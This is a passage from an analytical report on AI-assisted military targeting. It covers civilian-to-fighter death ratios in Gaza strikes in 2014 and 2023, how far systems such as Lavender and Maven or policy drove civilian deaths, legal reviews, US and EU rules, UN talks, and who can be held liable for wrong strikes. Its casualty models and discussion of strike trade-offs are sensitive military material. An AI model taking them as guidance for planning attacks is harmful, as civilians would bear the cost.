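The model leaves out several things. Wrongly listed civilians probably spend more nights at home than fighters do, which would raise the ratio for strikes on homes. Some houses contain more than one fighter, which would lower it. The figure for attacks outdoors is a best case, because it assumes the weapon hits the target and nobody else is close enough to be hurt.

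### Why the ratios for people and buildings are not comparable

In the table, the figure of 14 for a man at home counts deaths per fighter killed, while the figure of 1.1 for a building with a warning counts deaths per building destroyed. The military gain from each may be very different, so the table does not show that the building is a target 12 times better. A valid building could be a store of 200 rockets or a workshop that an armed group could replace in a week, and a valid person could be a brigade commander or a recruit who guards a gate.

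One of Abraham's sources called the supposed junior militants "garbage targets" because killing them achieved so little. The source still considered striking them more ethical than striking evacuated high-rises, which the source believed the army had destroyed only for deterrence. The high-rise strikes would have killed far fewer people, but a tower is not a lawful target if destroying it brings no military advantage.

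The number of deaths per target also excludes injuries and homelessness. A strike on a tower after a warning to residents may kill nobody but still leave dozens of families homeless.

The ratios are more useful for comparing ways of attacking the same target. A commander can compare bombing a fighter's house with attacking him on a road, or bombing a depot with and without a warning. The military gain is then roughly the same, although a warned enemy may save some equipment, and a fighter may not appear on the road if the army waits to attack him there.

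### Strikes on homes in 2014

The 2014 war in Gaza offers a test from before Israel used The Gospel or Lavender in combat. For Associated Press' *AP Exclusive*, reporters examined 247 air strikes that killed people in homes or adjoining yards. They visited most of the sites, interviewed survivors and collected hundreds of death certificates. They counted 844 dead:

- 508 children, women and older men, whom the agency presumed to be civilians;
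- 96 confirmed or suspected militants;
- 240 males aged 16 to 59 whose names did not appear on militant websites or on street posters honouring fighters.

The ratio of civilian to militant deaths depends on how many of those 240 people were civilians. If they all were, the strikes killed 7.8 civilians for each militant, and if they were all militants, the figure was 1.5. Both are well below the model's 14, mainly because each strike killed fewer people than in the model, an average of 3.4 including militants. If three other people were in each house instead of ten, the model would give a ratio of about 4.3. That falls between 1.5 and 7.8, but the range is so wide that many other models would also fit it.

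The figures also mix different kinds of target. Israel said militants used the houses to hide weapons, fighters and command centres, but it refused to say what it was attacking in each case. Some strikes may have targeted buildings with a military use, and for those the number of fighters killed is a poor measure of the military gain.

An army spokesman objected that nobody could draw broad conclusions from a small share of Israel's 5,000 air attacks. That is a good reason not to apply the figures to the whole air campaign, but the agency tried to count every known strike that killed people in a home. Its method leaves out houses where everyone escaped after a warning, and including them would lower the average number of deaths per strike.

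In *ASSOCIATED MESS*, Behar and Weiss (2015) objected that lists of possible strikes came from two human rights groups critical of Israel, and suggested that misfired Palestinian rockets might have hit some of the houses. They also found that a photo caption described Mostafa Malakeh as a Hamas policeman, although a memorial video identified him as a local commander in Hamas's military wing.

The last criticism affects the count of militants, since other fighters may also have looked like civilians. But Malakeh was about 30, so he belonged with either the 96 or the 240, and the range of 1.5 to 7.8 already allows for mistakes between those groups. His wife and two of his children, who died in the same strike, remain among the 508. Misfired rockets are a more serious problem, because each one would add deaths that Israel did not cause. The agency acknowledged that the damage its reporters inspected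 was not always conclusive.

### Families killed in late 2023

By 10 November 2023, at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members, according to UN data cited by +972 Magazine. Twenty families lost that many in the whole of the 2014 war. The UN did not collect the 2023 figures itself. An earlier UN update, republished by the Palestinian news outlet IMEMC, attributes such figures to Gaza's health ministry.

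The war was also much deadlier overall. *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2023), an update from the UN humanitarian office OCHA, gives the ministry's death toll by 10 November as 11,078, including 4,506 children and 3,027 women. A preliminary UN count for 2014 was 2,205. Total deaths were therefore about five times as high, while the number of families that lost ten or more people was almost 16 times as high. Relative to total deaths, such losses were roughly three times as common as in 2014.

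The ministry also counted 189 families that had lost six to nine members and 549 that had lost two to five. Even if every family lost only the minimum for its group, the ministry's three groups account for 5,352 people, or 48 per cent of the dead. Abraham cites a UN figure of 6,120 deaths in 1,340 families during the first month. The ministry's three groups contain only 1,050 families, so the two counts may define a family differently.

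These deaths are consistent with a policy of bombing people at home, but they do not prove that listed people were the targets. Relatives had crowded together for safety, so a strike on any house could kill more of them. At least 42 people died in the Malaka family's house, where the target was a tunnel. A family could also lose ten members in several strikes.

Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 individual incidents of civilian harm in October 2023, in which at least 5,139 civilians died. More than nine in ten of the women and children who died were killed in incidents involving residential buildings. Airwars found public evidence that any militants had died in only 26 incidents, in which at least 522 civilians and between 32 and 60 militants were killed.

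That is 8.7 to 16.3 civilians per militant. The model's figure of 14 falls within this range partly by coincidence. These strikes killed an average of 20 civilians, twice as many as in the model, but by definition they exclude cases in which the target was absent.

Airwars may overstate the ratio, because it leaves out strikes that killed only militants and presumes that people are civilians unless it finds evidence otherwise, and armed groups often do not announce their losses. The number of strikes left out could be large. The Irish Times' *Israel’s strikes on Gaza are some of the most intense this century* (2023) reports an Israeli claim of more than 7,000 targets struck in 19 days, whereas Airwars had identified about 800 incidents of civilian harm for October, including 200 it had not yet published. Many strikes must have harmed nobody, or harmed people whom researchers had not recorded.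 It would therefore be wrong to say that only 26 of the army's strikes killed a militant.

The UN human rights office later verified 8,119 deaths from the first seven months of the Gaza war, and nearly 70 per cent of the dead were women and children, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Nearly 70% of Gaza war dead women and children* (2024). Gulf News' *UN* reports that about 80 per cent of the verified deaths happened in residential buildings or similar housing. The office warned that its rule of at least three independent sources partly explains the 80 per cent figure. Deaths in a collapsed house may be easier to verify than the death of someone alone in a field, because neighbours and relatives can confirm who was inside.

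### Named fighters in an Israeli database

The best evidence on how many fighters died comes from Israel's military intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures from a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israel considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the list recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then.

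If everyone not counted as a fighter was a civilian, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians, or about five for each fighter. Counting only fighters whose deaths are certain raises the civilian share to 86 per cent.

The calculation probably undercounts fighters. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the database excluded fighters whose bodies nobody could identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the omissions would have to be very large to support Israel's public claims. A ratio of two civilians per fighter would mean that about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, roughly twice as many as the database recorded. A ratio of one to one would require 26,500 fighters.

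Israeli officials gave higher totals, including 17,000 in August 2024 and 20,000 in January 2025. The totals rose and fell, dropping from 17,000 to 14,000 in two months, although a cumulative death count cannot fall. A security source said earlier estimates relied largely on commanders' reports of how many people their troops had killed. The database links each fighter recorded as certainly dead to a specific piece of intelligence, which makes it more credible, but the journalists saw only the totals and could not verify the documents behind the list.

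The number of civilian deaths is also uncertain. Studies cited in the investigation suggest that the ministry's count may be tens of thousands too low, which could raise the civilian share. The army did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without giving the correct ones.

| Evidence | Civilian deaths per fighter killed | Main reason for caution |
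|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, strikes on homes in 2014 | 1.5 to 7.8 | Nobody knows how many of 240 men were fighters |
| Airwars, 26 incidents in October 2023 | 8.7 to 16.3 | Excludes strikes that killed only fighters |
| Israeli database and health ministry, to May 2025 | 5.0 to 6.2 | Misses unnamed fighters and covers every kind of attack |
| Israeli officials, 2023 and 2024 | 1 to 2 | No published list of the dead |

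The database cannot show what the targeting software contributed, because it includes fighters who died in ground combat and the ministry's total includes civilians whom soldiers shot. The resulting ratio of civilian to fighter deaths should be lower than the ratio for strikes on homes, since soldiers in a battle can kill fighters who have no family nearby.

### When targeting people can spare civilians

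The model's lowest figure for risk to civilians is for an attack on one person. An army that finds a fighter alone can use a small weapon, avoid destroying homes and choose a time when nobody else is nearby. An army attacking a depot on a crowded street has fewer options, because the depot will be on that street at any hour.

The officers' testimony supports this argument, because they did not describe the deaths of families as an unavoidable result of targeting people. A., another of the officers, told Abraham that the army bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option" because it was much easier. If that is right, the danger to families came mainly from where the army chose to attack the suspects.

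To keep civilian deaths anywhere near 0.11 per fighter when attacking an individual, the army needs independent evidence of the target's role, someone who can see him just before the strike, and a weapon whose blast will not reach other people. Most importantly, commanders have to call off the strike if he meets his children on the road.

These conditions make the method slow. Israel says that Hamas fighters hide among civilians, and many spend much of their time in tunnels, so an army may wait weeks for a chance to attack one of them alone. If the army could make only 20 such strikes in the time it would take to bomb 100 homes, it would kill 18 fighters and two civilians under the model's other assumptions. Bombing the homes would kill 72 fighters and 1,008 civilians. That is 54 more fighters and 1,006 more civilians, or nearly 19 additional civilians for each additional fighter.

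A commander who believes those 54 fighters are about to attack could argue that waiting would also lead to deaths, but this argument is harder to make when the targets are junior militants.

### When targeting buildings can spare civilians

A building stays where it is, so an army can check its use, warn the people inside and strike when they have gone. The harm then falls mostly on property. In November 2018 the Israeli air force bombed high-rises, shopping centres and a television station in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine, an air force officer said at the time that the strikes had killed no one and that the air force had made sure people had left the buildings and their surroundings. JINSA says Israel also struck 20 towers in 2021 without killing a civilian in them.

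Those operations show that evacuation can work even in a crowded city. A successful evacuation is not evidence that the target was worth destroying, and some of the officers who described these operations thought the targets were not. Being able to empty a building may even tempt planners to choose a weak target, because the expected number of deaths is zero.

The warning also has to reach the people in the particular building, and they need enough time to leave and somewhere safe to go. On 2 December 2023, a strike destroyed a six-storey building in the Jabalia refugee camp 90 minutes after Israeli forces dropped leaflets ordering residents of the area to leave. OCHA's *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* cites initial media reports that more than 100 people were killed, many of whom had already fled from other places. The update does not identify the target, so it is unclear whether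 the army meant to hit the building or someone in it.

A warning quickly becomes less effective as more people stay. In the model, if only five of the ten occupants leave, there are 5.6 deaths per valid building instead of 1.1. People may stay because they are ill, have nowhere else to go, or have seen earlier warnings pass without a strike. An army that watches the doors can find out how many remain and wait longer, as Israeli officers said they did with towers before October 2023.

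An attacker cannot always warn civilians and wait for them to leave before striking a lawful target. A crew about to launch a rocket will fire it before the neighbours can leave, and a warning would spoil a surprise strike at the start of a war. The American missiles at Minab came on the first morning of the war, when a warning for the naval base would have given away the attack. Without a warning, the safety of nearby civilians depends entirely on earlier checks.

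### Software and policy

Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Targeting software mainly affects the number of strikes, by supplying candidate targets. Rules on casualty limits, weapons, warnings and the place of attack mainly affect the deaths per strike, although a low casualty limit also prevents some strikes.

In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) argues that an army's operating procedures ultimately determine what its AI does. The same system could make targeting more discriminating with a high threshold for identification and nearly indiscriminate with a low one. Sylvia concludes that the Israeli army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. The model supports the general argument, but the threshold does not seem to be the most important rule. If officers may kill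 ten relatives along with each target, more than 12 civilians die for each fighter even with an almost perfect threshold.

There is good evidence that the policies did not depend on the software. In 2014, at least 60 per cent of the people the Associated Press counted as killed in strikes on homes were presumed civilians. Amnesty International (2014) documented eight attacks without warning on inhabited family homes that year. The idea of using overwhelming force against civilian infrastructure to deter an armed group and turn the population against it is older. +972 Magazine traces it to the "Dahiya doctrine", which grew out of Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

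The timing of events in October 2023 also suggests that the unexamined use of Lavender's lists did not cause most of the deaths of whole families. The army's leadership raised the civilian casualty limit within hours of Hamas's attack, about two weeks before officers reportedly received approval to adopt the lists without examining them. If that approval had caused most of these deaths, the rate should have risen afterwards, but it fell. The health ministry counted 192 families with ten or more dead by 26 October, or almost ten new families a day, and 120 more over the next 15 days, or eight a day.

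This is only a rough test, because officers had already been using Lavender as an aid, many residents had left the north by late October, and rescuers took days to find bodies. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that large numbers of family deaths began with automatic approval.

The choice of weapons also affected the risk to civilians. The army said that in the first five days it had dropped 6,000 bombs weighing 4,000 tons on 2,687 targets, an average of about one and a half tons per target. It published video clips of strikes to show their precision, and Airwars matched the clips to 17 incidents that killed at least 448 civilians.

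Software still made a difference, because it is hard to attack every member of an armed group without a list of the members and a way to find them. If officers had kept investigating a few dozen people by hand, the new limits would have applied to far fewer strikes on people, though the army could still have bombed thousands of buildings from its existing target bank.

An invented example shows why nobody can give a single figure for the software's share of the deaths. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that each kill two civilians, or 200 in total. Looser rules alone raise the average per strike to ten, and the total to 1,000. Software alone raises the number of strikes to 1,000, and the total to 2,000. Both changes together raise the total to 10,000. Of the 9,800 additional deaths, looser rules alone would cause 800 and software alone 1,800. The other 7,200 happen only because the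 army made both changes.

Deaths reported during one week in May 2025 suggest that civilians were still in danger at home after the mass use of Lavender ended. The UN counted 629 reported deaths that week, and attacks on houses and tents for displaced people caused at least 358 of them, according to UN News' *Gaza* (2025). More than a year earlier, officers had told Abraham that the army no longer carried out mass strikes on junior militants at home. Other software may have proposed some of the later targets, but the army was clearly still willing to strike places where families were sheltering.

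Airwars recorded 195 incidents in October 2023 that each killed at least ten civilians. These made up about a third of the fatal incidents but caused 3,929 of the 5,139 recorded deaths, or 76 per cent. If all of these were planned strikes, a stricter casualty limit that barred any attack likely to kill ten or more civilians could have prevented those deaths without any change to the software that selected targets.

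A limit would have worked only if planners had known how many people were inside. The army's formula could have given an estimate of about three occupants for the Malaka family's house when it held 52, so a limit of nine, or even five, would not have prevented that strike.

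## Who oversees these systems and who answers for a wrong strike

Armed forces write most of the rules for targeting software themselves and can change them quickly. The Israeli army, for example, raised its civilian casualty limit within hours of Hamas's attack. Outside controls include legal reviews, national directives and treaties before a system enters use, and investigations and courts after a strike. Governments designed most of these controls for weapons, so they often don't cover software that only recommends targets.

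### Whether the software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. The US military reviews new weapons under its own policy.

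A new missile clearly needs a legal review, but software that ranks buildings or people may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers generally use "means" for weapons and the equipment used to attack with them, and "method" for how armed forces use them. The case against reviewing the software is that it injures nobody, and that a definition broad enough to include it might also cover maps, binoculars and ordinary databases. The case for a review is that a program that picks 37,000 people from a population of 2.3 million can affect who dies far more than a new model of bomb does.

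Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that the Israeli army's digital tools are not weapons, but that the laws of war restrict how the army may use them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) referred to an "AI-enabled method of warfare" and described the duty of review as an important way to learn how such systems behave. The two positions are compatible, because an army can adopt a new way of attacking without adopting a new weapon.

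Treating the software as part of a method is useful in practice because the review must then examine the procedure for using it. When the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists unexamined, the method changed, though the program may not have. A lawyer's approval of Lavender as a research aid would not have covered this later use. A useful review would therefore set conditions, such as a minimum threshold and the evidence an officer must read, and require a new review if commanders wanted to relax them.

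Reviewers also need test results, and Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it. One of its examples is ASGARD, a British targeting system that the government presented as cutting work from hours or days to minutes. The Ministry of Defence signed the contract in January 2025, and troops used a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. Exercises can reveal faults, but Human Rights Watch warns that simulations and field trials give only a partial picture of how a system fails, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to its performance in another.

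### American policy and the European exemption

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that federal law itself does not clearly require human control when an AI-enabled weapon selects and attacks a person.

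Most decision support seems to fall outside the directive. Its definitions mention software that identifies, ranks or points out targets, but only as a function of a weapon system, and a headquarters program such as the Maven Smart System is not part of any particular weapon. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the annual defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to congressional committees. Congress does not receive these reports for systems outside the directive, because they need no waiver.

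The House version of the 2027 defence bill would close part of this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision telling the Pentagon to set rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The provision names target development and weaponeering, the choice of weapon for a target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that a traditional planning staff has built-in checks because it includes many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also wants Congress to oversee such systems, but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves.

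The Senate's version is more detailed. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a review of the year's bills, the Senate bill would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to sort systems into two levels of risk, test them in realistic conditions, record failures, and train staff to question and override the output. Like the House bill, it does not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs.

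Neither version was law when these reviews appeared. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war in Iran. Negotiators from the two chambers normally agree on a compromise text, which Congress tends to pass in December or January.

While Congress debated new safeguards, the Pentagon was weakening a programme it had built up since 2021 to help commanders foresee, prevent and investigate civilian harm. Just Security reports that the programme's resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although its policies formally remain in force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which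 develops training and doctrine. An official told the magazine that only Congress could remove the legal requirement to have the centre.

The retired general David Deptula doubts that a system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with a power such as China, where the pace and scale would be much greater. This is a fair objection to procedures that take days for each target, but a weaker reason to cut staff, because a faster war produces more strikes to check and investigate.

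The European Union has the most extensive AI law of any large jurisdiction, but its AI Act exempts systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A company that sells the same product to hospitals and an army must still comply with the act for the civilian version. The exemption leaves military decision support to international law, and states disagree about whether that law requires such systems to be reviewed at all.

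### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, but they started discussing other military AI there much later. The table lists the main efforts.

| Effort | Does it cover decision support? | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross recommendations on military AI | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, 2023 | Yes, as a form of military AI | No |
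| Summits on responsible military AI, from 2023 | Yes, as a form of military AI | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, 2025 | Yes, as a form of military AI | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, 2025 | No, it concerns autonomous weapons | No |
| Rules that governments agreed in November 2026 to draft | Probably not | Undecided |

The efforts that cover decision support do not bind anyone, and the only one that might eventually bind states probably leaves it out.

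The Red Cross gives the most specific advice on what an army should do when something goes wrong. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, the Red Cross recommends reviewing AI systems after operations, and retesting or suspending them if doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

The United States launched the Political Declaration, whose supporters promise measures including legal reviews, training and a responsible human chain of command. Summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 produced a call to action and a "blueprint", respectively. Human Rights Watch credits these efforts with raising awareness, but argues that vague language about "responsibility" can obscure states' existing duties. For example, an army that promises to use AI responsibly may seem to be making a concession when the law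 already requires it to verify its targets.

The General Assembly passed resolution 80/58 in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those voting against, and Iran abstained, according to the United Nations. The resolution set up informal talks on military AI, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The talks only have to produce a written factual summary for a General Assembly committee, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. At the talks, Human Rights Watch asked governments for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says the talks could grow into a permanent forum, but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make rules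 together.

The separate talks on autonomous weapons are further along. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, affirms that international law applies to these weapons. An expert group in Geneva spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

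The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

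According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the expert group's mandate concerned "lethal autonomous weapon systems". If the new rules cover only those systems, they could give governments an incentive to avoid the rules by having an officer approve each of the machine's choices after a few seconds, since the system would then count as decision support.

### What a prosecutor must prove

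A strike on the wrong person or building is not automatically a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor generally has to prove intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, this means proving that the accused meant to attack people and knew they were civilians. Some courts have accepted less, including the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) was enough. Carelessness alone is not a war crime under either standard, although an army can punish it under its own disciplinary rules.

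A machine's recommendation can help an analyst defend against a criminal charge over a wrong strike. Suppose an analyst approves a strike on a teacher whom software has rated as a militant. The analyst can say that the rating was high, that superiors had described the system as 90 per cent accurate, and that the required check took 20 seconds. If the analyst sincerely believed the man was a fighter, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove intent to attack a civilian, and would need evidence of a specific warning, such as a message in the file that the man's phone had changed hands.

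The same recommendation can strengthen a case against the commander who set the rules. According to the officers, the army tested Lavender and found that about one name in ten was wrong. If a commander approves 44 strikes from such a list, and the errors are independent, the chance that every target is correct is about 1 per cent (0.9⁴⁴). After several hundred strikes, the commander can be practically certain that some of them hit civilians, even without knowing which of the dead were civilians.

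International courts have not settled whether a commander's certainty that a campaign will include mistaken strikes can replace knowledge about a particular victim. A defence lawyer would point out that some mistakes are practically certain in any large war, and that an army that measures its errors should not be worse off than one that doesn't. The objection is sensible, because commanders who fear prosecution might stop measuring. A court would do better to ask how the commander responded to the error rate. If ten more minutes of checking per file would have prevented many of the errors, and the commander abolished that check for targets who posed no urgent threat, the error rate is strong evidence of recklessness.

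Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop crimes by people under their command. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor can show that a military commander should have known about the crimes, which is easier than proving that the commander did know. But the subordinates must have committed a crime. If misleading software caused them to make honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, and the prosecutor has to base the case on the commander's own decisions.

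When the target is a building, an outdated record can support the same defence of honest mistake. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If a commander saw a warning about the school's file and went ahead without a good reason, the case would look much more like recklessness. A general notice that some files were old would be weaker evidence of recklessness.

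Andersin recommends that commanders learn more about how these systems work and take enough time to verify the targets they generate. Such training could prevent mistakes. It would also make it harder for commanders to plead ignorance, for example by claiming to have mistaken a score of 80 for an 80 per cent probability.

### The state

A state can be responsible for a wrong strike even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and customary law contains a similar rule. A claimant must show that the attack broke an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. The state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming software that its forces chose to use. Human Rights Watch says that an army that adopts a faster method of attack should not be able to use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping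 checks.

Victims' families have difficulty finding a court that will hear their claims. They cannot sue at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. National courts usually give foreign governments immunity for military acts. In American courts, the law excludes claims against the United States that arise from combat in wartime. Governments sometimes make voluntary payments without admitting liability, but claimants then depend on the military's own assessment, as Barakat, who survived the attack near Barisha, found.

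### Software suppliers and cloud providers

To convict a supplier's employee of assisting a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that someone committed the crime. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must also prove that the employee helped for the purpose of facilitating it. Some other courts have accepted proof that the employee knew the help would contribute to the crime. Selling a general system for analysing intelligence would seldom meet either test. The case would be stronger if the company kept adapting a product after learning that its customer was using it to attack civilians.

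Civil claims face different obstacles. Relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat. American law also protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications, if it warned the government of dangers it knew about. A company that knew its targeting software did not check the age of the data, and did not tell the government, could find it harder to use this defence.

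A cloud provider is further removed from the strike. It may store intercepted calls or run another company's software without seeing either, so it is especially hard to prove that the provider knew what they were used for. Its contract may give it more influence over the customer than the law does. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not its customer's data. A supplier can stop some misuse this way without proving a crime, but it may not learn what the customer did with the data.

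A customer can also refuse a supplier's conditions. Just Security reports that the Pentagon rejected safeguards Anthropic had proposed for its contract in early 2026, labelled the company a supply chain risk when it objected, and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflicts. Human Rights Watch applies these principles to suppliers of military AI. The principles are useful to investors, employees and campaigners, but do not themselves give the victims of a strike a right to sue.

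Even the suppliers behind a strike can be hard to identify. In June 2026 a senior Pentagon AI official made a sworn statement in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, the official said that a government version of the company's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. The public learned of Grok's role only from the court filing.

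### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an autonomous weapon could kill someone and nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmer could not have predicted the machine's choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Other writers call this a responsibility gap. Decision support seems to avoid the problem because a person approves each strike. Just Security similarly argues that people remain legally responsible, although AI may make it harder to establish who did what.

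If the officers' accounts are accurate, the reply applies well to Lavender, because someone knowingly accepted the error rate and dropped the fuller checks, even if no one chose to kill a particular civilian. So there is no gap in responsibility, but outsiders do not know who made the decision.

Criminal liability works less well when the cause of a wrong strike is an outdated building record. An analyst may have failed to update the entry, a colleague may have trusted it, a planner may have copied it, and a commander may have approved the strike on the assumption that the others had done their jobs. Each person's failure might be too small for a criminal conviction, even if together the failures led to the destruction of a school.

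Software can make this worse by dividing knowledge among more people. A data scientist may know the error rate, an analyst may know what is in the file, and a commander may know how much the target matters. If none of them knows all three, none can judge whether the strike is justified. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for AI agents in general, which is that technical records can show that a program had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each system to an identified legal person.

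A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements. Investigators would then know whom to question first. The rule would be fair only if that commander received the system's error rates and the age of the evidence, and had the power to stop the strikes. Otherwise the army could blame a junior officer for a policy that senior leaders chose.

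### Who investigates, and what they have found

No official inquiry has published findings on how a targeting system contributed to a wrong strike. The US military has not released its second review of Barisha or its report on Minab. In Israel, the army's own lawyers decide whether to open criminal cases, and no publicly known indictment concerns a strike that The Gospel or Lavender proposed.

Armies can investigate quickly if they want to. In April 2024 the Israeli army dismissed two officers and published its main findings four days after a drone attack killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. Most of the victims were foreigners whose governments had demanded answers, support that families in Gaza seldom have.

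Investigations of human error also suggest that prosecutions over AI-assisted strikes will be rare. After US forces destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. It disciplined nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul. The inspector general who examined that strike was outside the units involved but belonged to the Air Force. Shamsi (2022), in written answers to a Senate committee, cited New York Times reporting on basic flaws in how the Pentagon had dismissed claims of civilian casualties. If a military wrongly dismisses a claim, it won't examine what its software did.

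The ICC is independent of the armed forces but has limited jurisdiction. It can normally prosecute crimes committed on the territory of its member states or by their citizens. The United States, Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Syria and Somalia are not members, but the court has accepted the State of Palestine as one. Gaza is therefore the main strike location discussed here that falls within its jurisdiction.

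In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Most of the allegations concerned the restriction of food and other supplies. The judges also found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men were responsible, as superiors, for attacks on civilians, but said the prosecution's material allowed such findings for only two incidents. This shows how much evidence a court needs about each attack, even in a war with tens of thousands of attacks. Israel rejects the allegations and the court's jurisdiction.

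Legislatures can demand records without proving a crime, but they have to know what to ask for. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for defence officials about AI targeting and civilian safeguards. Officials have not always been eager to discuss limits. At a Senate hearing in spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named targeting among the uses of AI in which the United States had to "stay ahead", while Democrats worried about missing guardrails, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

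### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly included decision support. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

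Witnesses at a commission hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing put that concern on the congressional record, but it could not settle how reviews work in practice. No serving defence official was on the witness list, and the commission cannot pass legislation.

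### A pause and an independent audit

The Foreign Policy In Focus article proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. The article compares this to a software engineering practice in which, after too many failures, a company stops releasing new features until it has fixed the cause.

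The rule clearly helps if the fault could recur. A database that still lists one former military building as military probably lists others, and a phone-tracking system that cannot tell brothers apart will make the same mistake again. Waiting months for a full inquiry exposes other people to the same error.

There are also serious objections to the suspension rule. An enemy could invent casualties to trigger it. The article reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so switching it off could halt a campaign or force staff to improvise with methods they no longer practise. A commander might also delay acknowledging civilian deaths to avoid a suspension.

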